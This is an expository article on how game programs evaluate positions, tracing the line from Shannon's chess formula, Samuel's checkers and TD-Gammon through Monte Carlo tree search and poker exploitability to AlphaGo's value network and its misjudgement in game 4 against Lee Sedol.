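# Learned position evaluation in games, from AlphaGo to games with hidden information

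## Position evaluation in games before AlphaGo

A position evaluation is a number that estimates how well a game will turn out for a player from a given position. Programs for chess, checkers or Go need these estimates because they choose moves by looking ahead but usually cannot search to the end of the game. They stop the search early, use an estimate in place of the remaining play, and pick the move that leads to the best estimate. For decades, programmers mostly wrote the evaluation formula by hand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo showed that a deep neural network could supply the estimate in a game for which nobody had found a good formula.

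In perfect-information games such as Go, chess and checkers, every player sees the whole position. Poker is an imperfect-information game because each player holds cards that the opponent cannot see. The idea of a position's value comes from perfect-information games, where it is simplest.

### The value of a position

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so one number describes the result for both players. For example, White tries to maximize this number, and Black tries to minimize it. The game tree contains every possible continuation from the current position, which is its root. Each legal move is a branch to the resulting position, and the branches end at final positions, where the rules determine the result.

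Every perfect-information game has an optimal value function, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, write as $v^*(s)$. It gives the outcome from position $s$ when all players play perfectly. For two players and no dice, it follows from a simple rule, where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$:

$$v^*(s)=\begin{cases}\text{the result of the game} & \text{if } s \text{ is final}\\ \max_a v^*(s_a) & \text{if White is to move}\\ \min_a v^*(s_a) & \text{if Black is to move}\end{cases}$$

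Minimax search applies this rule from the bottom of the tree upward until it reaches the root.

For chess, $v^*$ takes only three values: a win for White, a draw, or a win for Black. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, noted that two players of unlimited intellect would therefore sit down, look over the pieces, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw. In a few games, $v^*$ is easy to calculate. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes shows whether a position is won or lost. A machine can therefore play Nim perfectly by looking one move ahead, as it could in any game where it knew $v^*$.

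Nobody has such a formula for chess, and computing $v^*$ by minimax is infeasible. With $b$ legal moves in each position, looking $d$ moves ahead means examining about $b^d$ sequences. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put $b$ at about 30. One move by each side then gives roughly $10^3$ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives $10^{120}$. A machine that examined one sequence every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

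### Stopping early: chess

Shannon's solution was to search only to a fixed depth, called the depth limit. Positions at that depth are called leaves. The program estimates the value of each leaf and then runs minimax on the small tree as if the estimates were true results.

Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. A search two plies deep (a ply is one move by one player) then reaches nine leaves.

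| White's move | Estimates after Black's three replies | Value passed back to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +9, +2 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +5 | −6 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest number, so each of White's moves is worth the minimum of its row. White takes the largest minimum and plays A. The best leaf in the table, +9, lies under B, but White gets there only if Black cooperates. (The three minima come from Shannon's own example; the other six numbers just fill out the rows.)

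For the estimate itself, Shannon turned the maxims of chess players into arithmetic:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K+9\,\Delta Q+5\,\Delta R+3\,(\Delta B+\Delta N)+\Delta P-0.5\,(\Delta D+\Delta S+\Delta I)+0.1\,\Delta M$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's count minus Black's. The letters $K, Q, R, B, N, P$ stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The letters $D, S, I$ stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weaknesses, and $M$ is the number of a side's legal moves. If White has a rook against Black's bishop and pawn, one more doubled pawn than Black, and six more legal moves, then $f = 5-3-1-0.5+0.6 = 1.1$, a small edge for White. Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration and called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates.

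Such a formula is reliable only in quiet positions. If the search stops after White's queen captures Black's queen but before Black recaptures, $f$ is nine points too high. Shannon therefore wanted the program to follow exchanges to their end before applying the formula.

In *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012) credit minimax search, sped up by pruning, for programs that outplayed the human world champions at chess, checkers and Othello. The best-known case is Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997.

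### Learning the evaluation: checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), adjusted the weights in its hand-written evaluation formula through play. It looked at least three plies ahead, searched further while captures were pending, and scored the positions at the end of the search with a weighted sum of 16 terms drawn from a list of 38, plus a separate term for the balance of pieces.

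Samuel's learning rule relied on the observation that a score obtained by looking several plies ahead is more trustworthy than one obtained by applying the same formula directly to the current position. If the look-ahead score was higher than the score the program had given the position a move earlier, the earlier score had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the terms that had raised it and less to those that had lowered it. If the look-ahead score was lower, the program did the reverse. Samuel wrote that with a perfect system of this kind, evaluating a position would be equivalent to always looking ahead to the end of the game.

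Samuel's checkers program also trained by playing against itself, which is now called self-play. One copy, Alpha, changed its weights after every move, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. Samuel took about three losses as a sign that Alpha was on the wrong track, and the program then set Alpha's largest weight to zero to force a change. He excluded the piece-balance term from the learning because, with its sign reversed, the program would have learned to lose its pieces.

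After eight to ten hours of machine play, Samuel's program played better checkers than he did, though that was a modest standard. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, says later versions were good but did not reach expert level. A person still had to think of the 38 terms, because Samuel had found no satisfactory way for a program to invent its own.

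Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, removed most of that dependence. Backgammon has no hidden information, but the dice make deep search impractical. There are 21 distinct rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each one, so every ply multiplies the tree by several hundred. A backgammon program's strength therefore depends heavily on its evaluation.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, used a neural network that took the board as input and returned the estimated chances of each kind of win for each side. The program scored the position after every legal move, played the move with the best score for the side whose turn it was, and did this for both sides. After each move it changed the network's weights $w$ by

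$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the network's estimate at step $t$, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the estimate at step $k$. The rule moves each estimate toward the next one. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the difference between $Y_{t+1}$ and $Y_t$ also corrects earlier estimates. At the end of the game, the true result replaces $Y_{t+1}$. This is the only step that uses information about who won. The rule shares Samuel's idea, but Tesauro's estimates are ultimately trained on actual results.

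TD-Gammon's network began with random weights, so its first games were random and could last thousands of moves. With only the raw board as input and 40 hidden units (the network's internal nodes), it still learned to play as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which he had trained on expert games and given hand-made features. Tesauro reports that this training took 200,000 games, while Sutton and Barto report 300,000. Once Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to the input, the new program was stronger than all earlier backgammon programs. Version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, and version 2.1, which also looked two plies ahead, lost by one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie.

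Forty games are weak evidence when dice affect the results. The analysis of individual moves gave stronger evidence. Experts compared the program's choices with the alternatives using rollouts, which estimate a position's value by playing it to the end thousands of times with different dice and averaging the results. Rollouts supported TD-Gammon on several points where it differed from the experts, and as a result tournament players dropped an opening play that had been standard for 30 years.

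Two of Tesauro's explanations for TD-Gammon's success matter for other games. The first is that the network could rank moves correctly even though its estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the gap between a good move and a slightly worse one. The positions a program compares when it chooses a move are very similar, so the errors in their estimates are also similar and largely cancel. The second is that the dice forced variety into the training games and ensured that even random play came to an end. Tesauro doubted that training would go as smoothly in chess or Go.

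### Go and Monte Carlo tree search

These methods worked poorly in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the one who controls more territory wins. Gelly and colleagues count about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess. A four-ply search therefore reaches about 1.6 billion leaves in Go and under 2 million in chess.

Go's size was only part of the difficulty, and perhaps the smaller part. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), Rémi Coulom pointed out that Go on a 9-by-9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn, yet the methods used in chess still failed to produce a program that could beat experienced humans. Programs lacked a good way to evaluate positions. Counting material works in chess because a player who is a rook ahead usually wins. In Go, one player's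 lead in territory is often balanced by the other's better strategic position, and a stone can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. The search also can't wait for a quiet position, because most Go positions are unsettled even when no capture is available. The best hand-written evaluations judged positions about as well as a beginner.

When nobody can write down what a position is worth, a program can still estimate its value by playing the game out and seeing who wins. The strongest deterministic policy available is a poor way to choose the moves, because it always produces the same game from a given position, so one recurring mistake distorts the estimate every time. Gelly and colleagues describe choosing moves partly at random, playing many games, and averaging the results. If $N(a)$ of these games begin with move $a$ and Black collects a total reward of $W(a)$ in them, the estimate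 for $a$ is $W(a)/N(a)$. Randomness varies the policy's mistakes from game to game, and it also separates positions that are easy to win from those that only one precise line of play can save. The backgammon rollout uses the same method, but in Go the program has to supply the randomness because there are no dice.

An average over random play is still not $v^*$. A move that loses to one brilliant reply looks fine if random opponents rarely find it. Monte Carlo tree search, which Coulom's 2006 paper introduced under that name, fixes this gradually by growing a tree and using the results so far to steer later games. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

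1. Starting from the current position, go down the tree, choosing at each node the move with the best score so far.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, play the game out with the rollout policy.
3. Add the result to the counts of every node on the path.
4. Add the first new position of that game to the tree.

The score in the first step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that have hardly had a chance. In UCT, the version that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári devised, Black's score for move $a$ in position $s$ is

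$$Z(s,a)=\frac{W(s,a)}{N(s,a)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $N(s)$ counts the games through $s$, $N(s,a)$ counts those that continued with $a$, and $C$ is a constant. Suppose $C=1$ and Black has tried one move 100 times, winning 55, and another 10 times, winning 5. The first scores $0.55+0.22=0.77$ and the second $0.50+0.69=1.19$, so the next game tries the second, which has the worse record but the more uncertain one. As the games pile up the bonus shrinks, good moves attract most of the visits, and the averages approach the minimax values.

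That convergence can be very slow. Coulom measured the errors along the way in 1,500 positions from self-play, comparing estimates after a given number of simulated games with a reference estimate after twice as many. With 128 games, the plain average of the results at a node was too low by 3.3 points of Go score on average, while the value of the best-looking move was too high by 37 points, because with so few games the best-looking move is usually the luckiest. By 262,144 games, both errors had fallen below one point. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, used a blend of the two estimates that moved from the average toward the value of the best-looking move as the number of games grew.

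Crazy Stone won a computer-Go tournament on the 9-by-9 board, though Coulom attributed much of that to luck over six rounds. In longer matches it still lost about two games in three to GNU Go, a conventional program. Programs then improved quickly. Before Monte Carlo methods, the strongest Go programs ranked at 6 kyu on the KGS server, a middling amateur level. By the time Gelly and colleagues wrote, the program Zen had reached 4 dan amateur, in the top 5% of some 30,000 ranked players. On the full board, programs still beat professionals only with a head start of six or more stones. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, judged programs far weaker than the best human players.

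Rollouts took the place of an evaluation function, but programmers could not get good estimates simply by strengthening the rollout policy. Gelly and colleagues note that a stronger policy can weaken the whole search because it is slower or too predictable. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added a learned estimate at the leaves.

### When players hold private information

Shannon remarked that players have perfect information in chess but not in Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces. Everything described above depends on perfect information, which lets a program evaluate the exact position it is in.

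*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the poker program ReBeL, includes a small dice game that shows what changes when players have hidden information. Two players each roll two dice, showing one and hiding the other. Player 1 rolls a hidden 3 and a visible 4, and player 2 rolls a hidden 5 and a visible 6.

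Everyone can see the 4 and the 6. This shared knowledge is the public state, and it is consistent with 36 possible situations, one for each combination of the two hidden dice. These situations form a six-by-six grid, with a row for each value of player 1's hidden die and a column for each value of player 2's. Player 2 knows that the true situation is in the fifth column, but not which of the six cells it is. Those six cells are player 2's information set, which is the set of situations that a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. Player 1's information set is the third row. In a perfect-information game, the grid has a single cell.

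In a game with hidden information, a strategy gives a probability for every legal action at each information set. These probabilities must be the same for every position in the set, since the player does not know which one they are in. Randomizing matters here in a way it does not in chess, because a poker player who always bets with a strong hand and never with a weak one reveals which kind of hand they hold.

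A player's actions reveal information about what they hold, and how much they reveal depends on the player's strategy. Suppose the dice game had a round of betting, and player 1's strategy was to raise always with a hidden 5 or 6, half the time with a 1 as a bluff, and never with a 2, 3 or 4. Each value has probability 1/6 before the betting. After a raise, Bayes' rule gives 40% for a 5, 40% for a 6 and 20% for a 1. These probabilities are player 1's range, which is the probability of each possible private holding at a public state, given that player's strategy. If player 1 bluffed more or less often, the same raise would produce a different range.

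Good play must also be defined for both players at once. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Formally, $u_p(\sigma'_p,\sigma_{-p})\le u_p(\sigma_p,\sigma_{-p})$ for each player $p$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma'_p$, where $u_p$ is player $p$'s expected winnings, $\sigma_p$ is that player's strategy and $\sigma_{-p}$ is the opponent's. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same expected winnings, called the value of the game. Programs commonly approach an equilibrium with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that plays against itself repeatedly and shifts toward the actions that would have done better.

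Real programs only come near an equilibrium, and exploitability measures how near. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a single player's strategy as

$$\text{expl}(\sigma_p)=\text{value of the game for } p\;-\;\min_{\sigma_{-p}}u_p(\sigma_p,\sigma_{-p})$$

Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, compared with an equilibrium, against an opponent who plays the best possible reply to it. In rock-paper-scissors played for one point a game, the value of the game is zero, and playing each option a third of the time has exploitability 0. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25 points a game. Exploitability measures only the worst case. Against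 someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy breaks even on average, while always playing paper wins every game.

### Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em

Most research on evaluation with hidden information has used one form of poker, heads-up no-limit. Heads-up means there are two players, and no-limit means a player may bet any amount up to all the chips in front of them. Before each hand, one player must bet the small blind and the other must bet the big blind, which is twice as large. They swap roles after every hand.

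The dealer gives each player two cards face down. There are $52\times51/2=1{,}326$ such pairs. After a round of betting, the dealer turns three cards face up on the table (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each stage, four rounds in all. At each decision a player can fold and give up the pot, match the opponent's bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five on the table wins.

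In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the public state is the face-up cards and the betting so far, and a player's information set adds that player's own two cards. A range is a list of up to 1,326 probabilities, one for each two-card hand a player could hold. The face-up cards rule out some hands, leaving 1,176 after the flop and 1,081 after the river. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that the game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, close to the roughly $10^{170}$ of Go.

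Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand, written mbb/g. With a big blind of 100 chips, 50 mbb/g is 5 chips a hand, which professionals consider a sizable margin. A player who folds every hand loses the small blind and the big blind in turn, an average of 750 mbb/g. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g. Exploitability is measured in the same unit but can differ greatly from match results. Moravčík and colleagues report a test of four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including some of the best from 2016, in which a specially computed opponent could beat each program by more than 3,000 mbb/g, over four times the loss from folding every hand.

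## AlphaGo's value network, 2015–2016

AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position and returns the estimate as a single number, so the search no longer depends on rollouts alone to evaluate a leaf position. Silver and colleagues describe the policy network as reducing the breadth of the search tree and the value network as reducing its depth.

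DeepMind trained the policy network first, because the value network needed a strong player's games to learn from.

### From human games to self-play

The training data came from 160,000 games that strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan, had played on the KGS server. These games contained 29.4 million positions. DeepMind trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board, to predict the move the human had played. The network had 13 layers, and its input was a stack of 48 grids of 19 by 19 points. Some grids marked each player's stones, and others marked simple facts such as how many empty points adjoin a group. For a position $s$ where the human played $a$, each training step moved the weights $\sigma$ in the direction that makes $a$ more likely:

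$$\Delta\sigma\propto\frac{\partial\log p_\sigma(a\mid s)}{\partial\sigma}$$

On positions kept out of training, the network's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time. The best result from any other group was 44.4%.

DeepMind also trained a much simpler policy for rollouts. It scored moves with a weighted sum of small local patterns and matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

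A network that predicts human moves also predicts human mistakes, so the next step was to train a copy of it to win. The copy, with weights $\rho$, played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, since a network that only ever meets its current self can become good at beating that one opponent and nobody else. After each game its weights changed by

$$\Delta\rho\propto\frac{\partial\log p_\rho(a_t\mid s_t)}{\partial\rho}\,z_t$$

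where $z_t$ is +1 if the player who moved at step $t$ won the game and −1 if that player lost. The rule makes all of the winner's moves more likely and all of the loser's less likely. In any single game this rewards some bad moves and punishes some good ones, but over many games good moves appear more often on the winning side. The run covered 10,000 batches of 128 games, 1.28 million in all, and took a day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

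The new network won more than 80% of its games against the one it started from. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Monte Carlo program that simulated 100,000 games per move. The new network used no search and drew each move from its own probabilities. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

### What the value network predicts

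For any policy $p$, the value of a position is the average result when both players choose all their remaining moves from $p$:

$$v^{p}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[z_t\mid s_t=s,\;a_{t\ldots T}\sim p\right]$$

AlphaGo's value network $v_\theta$ estimated the expected outcome of a game from a given position under a fixed self-play policy, $p_\rho$, rather than the outcome under perfect play, $v^*$. Silver and colleagues write the relation as $v_\theta(s)\approx v^{p_\rho}(s)\approx v^*(s)$. Training can make the first approximation good, but the second depends on how well $p_\rho$ plays.

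The value under perfect play, $v^*$, can differ greatly from the value under $p_\rho$. Suppose Black has one winning move, which $p_\rho$ plays 30% of the time, and White wins after any other move. With perfect play Black wins, so $v^*=+1$. Under $p_\rho$ the value is $0.3\times 1+0.7\times(-1)=-0.4$, and a value network that predicted this exactly would rate the position as bad for Black.

The value network had nearly the same design as the policy network, with one more input grid to show whose turn it was and a last layer that returned a single number between −1 and 1. An output of $v$ corresponds to a winning probability of $(1+v)/2$, so 0.4 means 70%. Training was a regression, meaning that the network saw a position and the result of its game, and each step reduced the squared difference between prediction and result:

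$$\Delta\theta\propto\frac{\partial v_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}\,\bigl(z-v_\theta(s)\bigr)$$

If the network returns 0.2 for a position that the player to move went on to win, the error is 0.8 and the training step raises the output. If that player lost, the error is −1.2 and the step lowers the output by a larger amount.

### Why whole games made it memorise

DeepMind first trained the value network on every position from the human games, each labelled with the game's winner. The network overfit, reaching a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones.

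Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same label, the game's result. The KGS collection had about 184 positions per game, so its 29.4 million examples contained only 160,000 separate results. A large network can reduce its training error by recognising which game a position comes from and returning that game's result, but this does not help it evaluate positions from new games. The policy network suffered much less from this problem because the human's next move is a new label at every position.

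DeepMind's solution was to take one position from each game, which required a very large number of games. It generated more than 30 million by self-play, in three phases:

1. Pick a random step $U$ between 1 and 450, and play the first $U-1$ moves with the policy network trained on human games.
2. Play one legal move completely at random.
3. Play the rest of the game with the self-play policy $p_\rho$, and record only the position right after the random move, together with the final result.

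The first two phases add variety, including positions that a strong player would rarely reach. In the third, $p_\rho$ plays every move after the recorded position, so the game's result, which serves as the label, is an unbiased sample of $v^{p_\rho}$.

| Training data | Error on training positions | Error on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| All positions from human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position from each self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

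The error on the training positions rose, as expected when a network can no longer memorise them. The two test sets contained different kinds of games, so their errors, 0.37 and 0.234, are not strictly comparable. The gap between training and test error is a better measure of overfitting, and it shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. DeepMind later avoided overfitting in another way. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), a single network learned from human games to predict both the next move and the winner, and training gave errors about the winner only a hundredth of the weight given to errors about the move.

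### How the search used both networks

Each branch of AlphaGo's search tree represented a move $a$ in a position $s$ and stored three main numbers. $N(s,a)$ counted the simulations that had passed through the branch, $Q(s,a)$ was the average evaluation of the leaves those simulations reached, and $P(s,a)$ was the prior probability that the policy network gave the move.

*Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly followed the move with the largest $Q(s,a)+u(s,a)$, where

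$$u(s,a)=c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

and $c$ was 5. As in UCT, the bonus $u$ shrinks as a move collects visits. The difference is that UCT gives every untried move the same claim to attention, whereas here a move with a prior of 0.001 gets a bonus 300 times smaller than an equally visited move with a prior of 0.3.

In the expansion step, once more than about 40 simulations had passed through a branch, AlphaGo added the resulting position to its search tree and ran the policy network on it once to set the priors for the next moves.

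*Evaluation.* AlphaGo judged the leaf $s_L$ in two ways. The value network returned $v_\theta(s_L)$, and the fast rollout policy played the game out once to a result $z_L$. The leaf value was a mixture:

$$V(s_L)=(1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L)+\lambda z_L$$

With $\lambda=0$ the program would use only the value network, and with $\lambda=1$ only rollouts. AlphaGo used $\lambda=0.5$.

*Backup.* The program added one to $N$ for each branch on the path and updated its $Q$ to include the new leaf value.

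Here is one simulation with invented numbers, all from Black's point of view. Black is to move and has two serious options. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 9 visits and $Q=0.20$. Move B has a prior of 0.4, 7 visits and $Q=0.30$. The total is 16 visits, whose square root is 4, so the scores are

$$\text{A: }0.20+5\times0.6\times\tfrac{4}{10}=1.40\qquad \text{B: }0.30+5\times0.4\times\tfrac{4}{8}=1.30$$

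The simulation follows A, then a reply by White that has 4 visits and an average of 0.15, and arrives at a leaf. The value network returns 0.30, a 65% chance for Black. The rollout ends in a loss, so $z_L=-1$ and

$$V=0.5\times0.30+0.5\times(-1)=-0.35$$

White's reply now has 5 visits and an average of $(4\times0.15-0.35)/5=0.05$. Move A has 10 visits and an average of $(9\times0.20-0.35)/10=0.145$. With 17 visits in total, A's score falls to 1.27 and B's rises to 1.33, so the next simulation tries B. If the rollout had been a win, $V$ would have been 0.65 and A would have stayed ahead at 1.37. One random game has a large effect at such small visit counts but almost none after thousands of simulations.

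When its search time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, because a few lucky evaluations can inflate a move's average more easily than its visit count. It resigned when the best available move had an average evaluation below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

AlphaGo's search took its prior move probabilities from the network trained on human moves, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the human-trained network worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a range of promising moves while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. However, AlphaGo was stronger with a value network trained on the self-play network's games than with one trained on the human-trained network's games.

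AlphaGo's playing strength depended on the speed of its networks as well as their accuracy. A Go position can be rotated and reflected into eight equivalent ones, and averaging a larger policy network's answers over all eight raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 57.0% but increased the time per position from 7.1 to 55.3 milliseconds. AlphaGo with this slower network won 5% of games against the standard version. The standard version picked one of the eight orientations at random for each evaluation, so the search averaged over orientations. It ran on 48 processors, which searched and played rollouts, and 8 GPUs, which computed the networks. A distributed version used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs.

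### The value network against rollouts

Silver and colleagues tested the value network on its own using positions from expert human games. For each position, they compared the error of a single evaluation by the network with that of an average over 100 rollouts. They did this for four rollout policies: uniformly random moves, the fast rollout policy, the human-trained policy network and the self-play policy network.

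The value network was consistently more accurate than the fast rollouts. It came close to the accuracy of rollouts with the self-play network, the strongest of the four rollout policies, while using 15,000 times less computation. A rough count gives the same factor, since 100 games of about 150 moves each require 15,000 runs of the policy network, while the value network runs once. At 3 milliseconds a run, those rollouts would take about 45 seconds for a single leaf, too long for a search that has to evaluate many thousands of leaves. Training the value network in effect did this computation in advance.

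The evaluation that is more accurate on individual positions does not necessarily make a program play better, so DeepMind ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. Each version ran on the same hardware with 5 seconds per move. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Policy network | Leaf evaluation | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
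| Yes | Value network and rollouts, $\lambda=0.5$ | 2,890 |
| Yes | Rollouts only | 2,416 |
| Yes | Value network only | 2,177 |
| Yes, with no search | None | 1,517 |
| No | Value network and rollouts, $\lambda=0.5$ | 2,077 |
| No | Value network only | 1,655 |
| No | Rollouts only | 1,457 |

In the versions marked "No", a simpler policy built from local patterns supplied the priors. Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program in the same tournament, was rated 1,929. AlphaGo with only its value network was therefore better than any earlier program, and it beat Crazy Stone in 74% of their games. No earlier Go program had reached that level with a learned evaluation and no rollouts.

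AlphaGo was much stronger when it combined the value network with rollouts than when it used either alone. The full program won 95% of games against the rollouts-only version and 99% against the version with only the value network. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the different weaknesses of the two estimates. The value network approximates the result of games played by a strong policy that is too slow to use in rollouts, while a rollout gives the exact result of a game played by a weak but fast policy. Averaging the two estimates reduces errors when they are wrong in different positions.

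The comparison between rollouts and the value network is less clear. With the policy network in place, rollouts alone rated 239 points above the value network alone, even though the value network evaluated single positions more accurately. The margin was smaller in direct games, where the rollouts-only version won 61% (95% confidence interval 52% to 69%). Without the policy network, the value network was 198 points ahead. One likely reason for the first result is that a search can average many rollouts from related positions, which removes much of their randomness, while running the value network again on the same position adds no new information. So the ablation shows that the 2015 value network was a strong addition to rollouts, but not that it could replace them. DeepMind replaced rollouts only in later versions.

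### Why the value of one policy was enough

AlphaGo played far better than $p_\rho$, the policy whose results its value network predicted. This may seem odd, because an estimate of how a weaker player would do from a given position is an indirect guide to the best move.

The values of a mediocre policy can be enough to produce a better one. This is the basis of policy iteration, an old method in reinforcement learning that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in their later paper. It alternates between policy evaluation, which estimates the value of positions under the current policy, and policy improvement, which uses those values to make a better policy. The simplest improvement is to choose, at each turn, the move that leads to the position with the highest value. If the values are exact, a player who does this scores at least as well against the old policy as the old policy does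 against itself.

In the earlier example with one winning move, Black's position has a value of −0.4 under $p_\rho$, even though Black can win, because $p_\rho$ misses the winning move 70% of the time. A program that searches one move ahead compares the positions after each move instead of averaging over them. The winning move leads to a position worth +1 and every other move to one worth −1, so the program chooses the winning move.

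A deeper search removes more such mistakes. AlphaGo used the fixed policy's value only at the leaves, and above them the simulations concentrated on the moves that did best for whichever player was to move. The remaining errors concern play beyond the leaves. Many do little harm because they largely cancel when the program compares similar positions, as they did in Tesauro's backgammon program.

The strength of $p_\rho$ also helped, and the value network did better when trained on games played by $p_\rho$ than on games played by the human-trained policy. Because both players in Go see the whole board, each position has a single well-defined value under a fixed policy, which the network can learn from the board.

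### The matches

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go, which included the strongest commercial and open-source programs. DeepMind then gave three opponents a four-stone handicap, letting them place extra stones before the game started. AlphaGo still won 77% of the games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. The distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version and every game against the other programs.

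Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the European championship three years running, played the distributed version between 5 and 9 October 2015 and lost all five formal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan also played five informal games at a much faster pace and won two. DeepMind and Fan had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count, but the other five suggest the match was somewhat closer than 5–0.

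In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean 9-dan professional who had won 18 international titles. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, each player had two hours and then three 60-second countdown periods, and the winner would receive a million dollars (*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016).

DeepMind had changed the program in the five months since the match with Fan. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report larger networks, longer training, and 48 TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks) in place of the GPUs. The most relevant change was to the value network's target. The network now learned from the results of fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, whereas its earlier training games had come from the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this several times, training each new value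 network on games played by a program that used the previous one, which was a small-scale form of policy iteration. In a later tournament between versions, the one that played Lee was rated 3,739 and the one that played Fan 3,144.

AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

### Game 4 as an evaluation error

Lee played White in game 4, and AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half. At move 78 Lee placed a stone in the middle of AlphaGo's area, a move that commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79 and resigned after move 180.

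Hassabis tweeted during the match that AlphaGo had believed it was doing well until move 87, and explained that he meant the output of the value network. WFAE (2016), an American public radio station, quoted the network's estimate as around 70% at move 79, with a sharp fall at move 87. AlphaGo therefore chose its moves for several turns using a badly wrong estimate.

It is less certain which position the network misjudged first. Go players who analysed the game afterwards found a stronger answer to Lee's move. A contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* wrote that a reply at L10 would probably have given Lee a much harder game. If that is right, 70% may have been a fair estimate before AlphaGo replied. The clear error came after the reply, when the program kept rating its positions as good when they were not.

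A value network trained on the results of a fixed policy can fail in this way. Suppose White can win only by finding three precise moves in a row, the policy finds each of them 30% of the time, and any slip lets Black win. Black's chance of winning under that policy is $1-0.3^3=97\%$. It is 91% after White's first precise move, 70% after the second, and zero after the third, so most of the drop comes at the last move. The estimate correctly predicts games between two such players, but it is useless against an opponent who sees the whole sequence. This is only an illustration, as DeepMind has not published the network's estimates for each move of the game, but the late drop matches what Hassabis described.

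Search should catch such a sequence, but the policy network may have made that harder. Google reported after the match that, according to DeepMind's data, move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. With a prior that small, the selection rule gives an untried move a bonus of only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations, so the program would hardly have examined the move before Lee played it. After he played it, the search started from the new position but would still have spent few simulations on any follow-up to which the policy network gave a low probability. Rollouts helped little because the fast policy was the weakest player in the system and the least likely to find a precise sequence.

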